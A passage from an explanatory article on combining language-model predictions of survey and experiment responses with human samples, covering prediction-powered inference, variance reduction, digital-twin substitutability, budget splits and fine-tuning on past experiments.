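Researchers can avoid most of these assumptions by measuring some people in both arms of the new experiment. *Prediction-powered inference* combines their outcomes with predictions for many more people. For each arm a, it estimates

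average outcome in arm a = Ȳ_a + λ_a × (P_a − p_a)

Ȳ_a is the average real outcome of the people measured in arm a, p_a is the model's average prediction for the same people, and P_a is its average prediction for a larger group that nobody measured. The weight λ_a determines how much the predictions count. The estimated effect is the treated arm's average minus the control arm's.

Suppose the insurer measures 200 members in each arm, has the model predict the outcomes of 10,000 others, and uses λ = 0.5 in both arms. These numbers are again invented.

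| Days of exercise | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded average of 200 members | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Average prediction for the same members | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Average prediction for 10,000 others | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Corrected average | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The recorded averages give an effect of 0.3 days. But the predictions suggest that the control arm happened to get members who were slightly more active than those in the treated arm. Correcting for this raises the estimate to 0.5 days.

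The model's level bias appears in both P_a and p_a, so it cancels. If the measured members are a random sample of the same population as the others, P_a and p_a are equal on average, however bad the model is. The correction therefore averages zero over repeated experiments and does not bias the estimate. Van Loon and Kanopka derive a family of such estimators and show that they are unbiased even in small samples.

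This guarantee holds only if the researcher uses the same model and prompt for both groups, does not choose λ to suit the result, and draws the larger group at random from the target population. If the insurer used personas of keen athletes instead of its members, P_a would be too high for reasons unrelated to chance.

Human data can protect the estimated effect even when the simulation is seriously wrong. In the organ donation experiment from *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, the digital twins got the direction of the effect wrong. When the researchers used the twins' predictions as a covariate in a regression, which amounts to choosing λ separately for each arm, the estimated effect was 4.4 percentage points, the same as from people's answers alone.

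### How much the predictions can save

An unbiased estimate isn't necessarily more precise. With the best λ, the variance of an arm's average falls by

variance reduction = ρ² / (1 + n / N)

where n is the number of people measured, N is the number with predictions only, and ρ is the correlation between predicted and real outcomes within the arm. If N is much larger than n, the reduction is simply ρ². The digital twins in Peng and colleagues' studies had an average correlation of about 0.20, which would save 4%, so 1,000 participants would be as informative as 1,042 without predictions. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25%, and one of 0.7 saves 49%.

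The best λ is close to the slope of a line that predicts real outcomes from simulated ones. When the predictions are useless, it is zero, and the formula returns the plain human average. The original version of prediction-powered inference fixes λ at 1. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) note in *mixedsubjects*, their software manual, that this is the same as an older method from survey statistics. Fixing λ at 1 increases the variance of the estimate when predictions are weak. If the predictions vary as much as the real outcomes, this happens whenever the correlation between the two is below 0.5.

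In both digital-twin experiments in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction*, fixing λ at 1 increased the variance, while the regression reduced it. For organ donation, where the correlation was about 0.13, the variance rose by 36% with λ fixed at 1 and fell by 2.1% with the regression. For green energy, where the correlation was about 0.37, it rose by 8% with λ fixed at 1 and fell by 13.7% with the regression.

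Ordinary records of past behaviour can be more useful than a language model's predictions. The same study analysed 5,000 users in an experiment on search results. Adjusting for a language model's predictions reduced the variance by 1.3%, adjusting for users' behaviour before the experiment by 15.5%, and adjusting for both by 16.4%. If the insurer already knows how much its members exercised last month, it may gain little from simulating them.

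### Whether digital twins can replace some participants

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, propose judging digital twins by their *statistical substitutability*. Twins meet this standard for a particular effect if a study that combines them with fewer people still gives valid inferences and is at least as precise as the full human study.

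In 12 experiments, GPT-4.1-mini simulated twins of the participants from their answers to hundreds of questions. The median correlation between twins and people within an arm was 0.028, and only two experiments had a correlation above 0.10. The highest, 0.260, would reduce the variance by at most 6.7%.

Matching the average effect did not indicate that the twins would be useful. In an experiment on framing, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for twins, but the correlation between their answers within arms was 0.003, so the twins did not help predict who would answer above or below the average. In the experiment with the highest correlation, the twins' effect had the wrong sign. Its predictions would still be the most useful of the 12 in a study that combined twins with human data, because human data can correct a wrong average but can't supply missing information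 about individuals.

Wang and colleagues considered a study that has recruited only 90% of its planned participants. To make up for the missing 10%, ρ² must exceed 0.10, so the correlation must exceed about 0.32. None of the 12 experiments reached this. When each experiment was simulated 500 times at its actual size, the twins never made up the shortfall. They sometimes did in a much smaller design, with 114 of 128 planned participants, because a weak correlation can look strong by chance in a sample that small. Even then, they did so in at most 17.8% of repetitions for any experiment.

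Perhaps these experiments had too little to do with the information the twins were given about people. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a survey in which Democrats and Republicans guessed how the other party saw them, so each person's party was directly relevant. The survey measured differences between the parties rather than an intervention's effect. Of six models, GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, 0.222, and the largest variance reduction from any model was 6.9%. That reduction depended on choosing the best λ using the complete human sample. When the researchers estimated λ from small samples, as they would have to in practice, the predictions often made the result less precise.

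In this survey, correcting the simulations with 500 human answers reduced GPT-5.4's average error in the differences between the parties from 26.5 to 3.7 points, and the error of the small model Llama 3.1 8B from 75.5 to 6.6. But the correction adds the difference measured in people and subtracts the simulated one, so most of the improvement may come from the human answers, which alone would have given a fairly good estimate.

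### Dividing a budget between people and predictions

Predictions cost so little that they may be worth adding even for a small gain in precision. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes software that uses pilot data to choose the estimator and the numbers of people and predictions.

The choice of estimator depends mainly on whether the researcher has one prediction for each person or two, one for each arm. With one, van Loon and Kanopka recommend a single λ if the model predicts equally well in both arms, and a separate λ for each arm if it doesn't. With two, they usually recommend subtracting one prediction from the other for each unmeasured person. If the model predicts that someone is unusually active, both predictions will be high, and the subtraction removes this shared part.

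Their worked example has a budget of 5,000 dollars, with people costing 5 dollars each and predictions costing one cent:

| Design | People measured | People with predictions only | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1,000 | 0 | 0.0595 |
| People and predictions | 970 | 7,500 | 0.0431 |

Spending the money for 30 participants on 15,000 predictions instead cuts the variance by almost half. But the predictions in this example are artificial, and their correlations with the outcomes are roughly 0.64 in one arm and 0.77 in the other. With a correlation of 0.2, the same split would give a standard error of about 0.0593, about the same as with people alone. A pilot to estimate the correlation is therefore worth running before buying the predictions, but it must be large enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.2 from one of 0.5.

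### Fine-tuning on past experiments

Researchers can train a model to give better answers instead of correcting its answers afterwards. Kolluri and colleagues built SocSci210 for this purpose, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 social science experiments, along with each participant's demographic traits and experimental condition. They fine-tuned two open models to predict a person's response from the traits, the condition and the question.

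They measured the result with the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance answers would have to move along a scale from 0 to 1 to turn the simulated distribution into the human one. The table compares the best fine-tuned model in each test with the same model before fine-tuning, a distribution in which all answers are equally common, and resampled human data.

| Distance from human answers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | All answers equally common | Resampled human data |
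|---|---|---|---|---|
| New studies (Qwen2.5-14B) | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.203 | 0.125 |
| New conditions of known studies (Llama 3 8B) | 0.219 | 0.063 | 0.180 | 0.090 |
| New questions in known studies (Llama 3 8B) | 0.224 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.086 |

For new studies, the model initially did no better than a prediction that all answers were equally common. Fine-tuning reduced the distance between its predicted distribution of answers and the human one by 26%, which made the distance 13% smaller than GPT-4o's. The reduction was 71% for new conditions of known studies and 49% for new questions.

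The result for new conditions doesn't show that the model learned how people respond to a new intervention, though it seems the most relevant result for someone who has one. The model's training data included people's answers to the same questions in other conditions of the same study. If most interventions have small effects, a model could do very well by repeating those answers and ignoring the new condition. Kolluri and colleagues don't include this baseline, which is another form of the zero reference.

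They also don't report how far off the estimated effects were. An arm's average can't be off by more than its distance, but with a distance of 0.063 in each arm, the effect could still be off by as much as 0.126, or three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale. As in Li and Ji's climate experiments, more realistic answers don't guarantee more accurate estimates of effects.

Fine-tuning also narrowed the gap in error between the demographic groups that the model simulated best and worst, by 10.6% on average. But the distance between simulated and human answers for these groups fell more, by 28.5%, so the gap grew relative to the remaining error. Like the other results, these figures measure how well the model simulates people's answers rather than the effects of an intervention.

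The choice of training data may affect how well a model predicts an intervention's effects. Persson and colleagues expect that training on ordinary user records would make a model better at imitating users but wouldn't teach it how they respond to changes. They are more hopeful about training on experimental records that show which arm each person was in, especially if the new intervention resembles the old ones. Gui and Toubia's grocery simulations also suggest describing the experiment's design in the training prompts.

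### What each route needs and guarantees

| Route | People measured in the new experiment | Other human data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration on past experiments | None | Many similar experiments | Correct effect if surrogacy and comparability hold |
| Predictions added to a human sample | A random sample in both arms | None, though a pilot helps | Unbiased or nearly unbiased effect, however poor the predictions |
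| Fine-tuning | None | Many responses from past experiments | None for the effect |

Hullman and colleagues class both fine-tuning and prompt adjustments as heuristic repairs. These can help researchers decide which experiment to run next, but good results on past data can't rule out a systematic error in the next simulation. For testing a hypothesis, Hullman and colleagues prefer methods that combine simulated and human responses under stated assumptions, but they warn that the gain in precision may be modest.

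Researchers can also combine the routes, for instance by pairing a fine-tuned model's predictions with a human sample. The model with the most realistic distribution may not be the best one for this. In Kolluri and colleagues' new studies, the training that brought Qwen's distribution closest to the human one lowered its accuracy for individuals from 72.9% to 69.5%. Training the model to prefer a person's real answer to someone else's raised that accuracy to 74.0% but improved the distribution less. Prediction-powered inference depends on information about individuals, so the second model might let researchers recruit fewer participants.

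For a company that would rather not run a full experiment, Persson and colleagues suggest choosing the size of a human pilot by comparing its cost with that of a wrong decision:

expected loss = pilot size × cost per participant + users × loss per user × probability of a badly wrong estimate

Suppose the insurer has 100,000 members, a wrong decision would cost 1 dollar per member, and a pilot costs 5 dollars per participant. A pilot with 1,000 people costs 5,000 dollars, so it pays for itself if it lowers the probability of a badly wrong estimate by more than 5 percentage points. If the insurer is considering another encouraging message, it can judge this probability from how well its calibrated simulation predicted the effects of earlier messages. It has no such record for payments, which it has never tried, so it has more reason to run a pilot for them.
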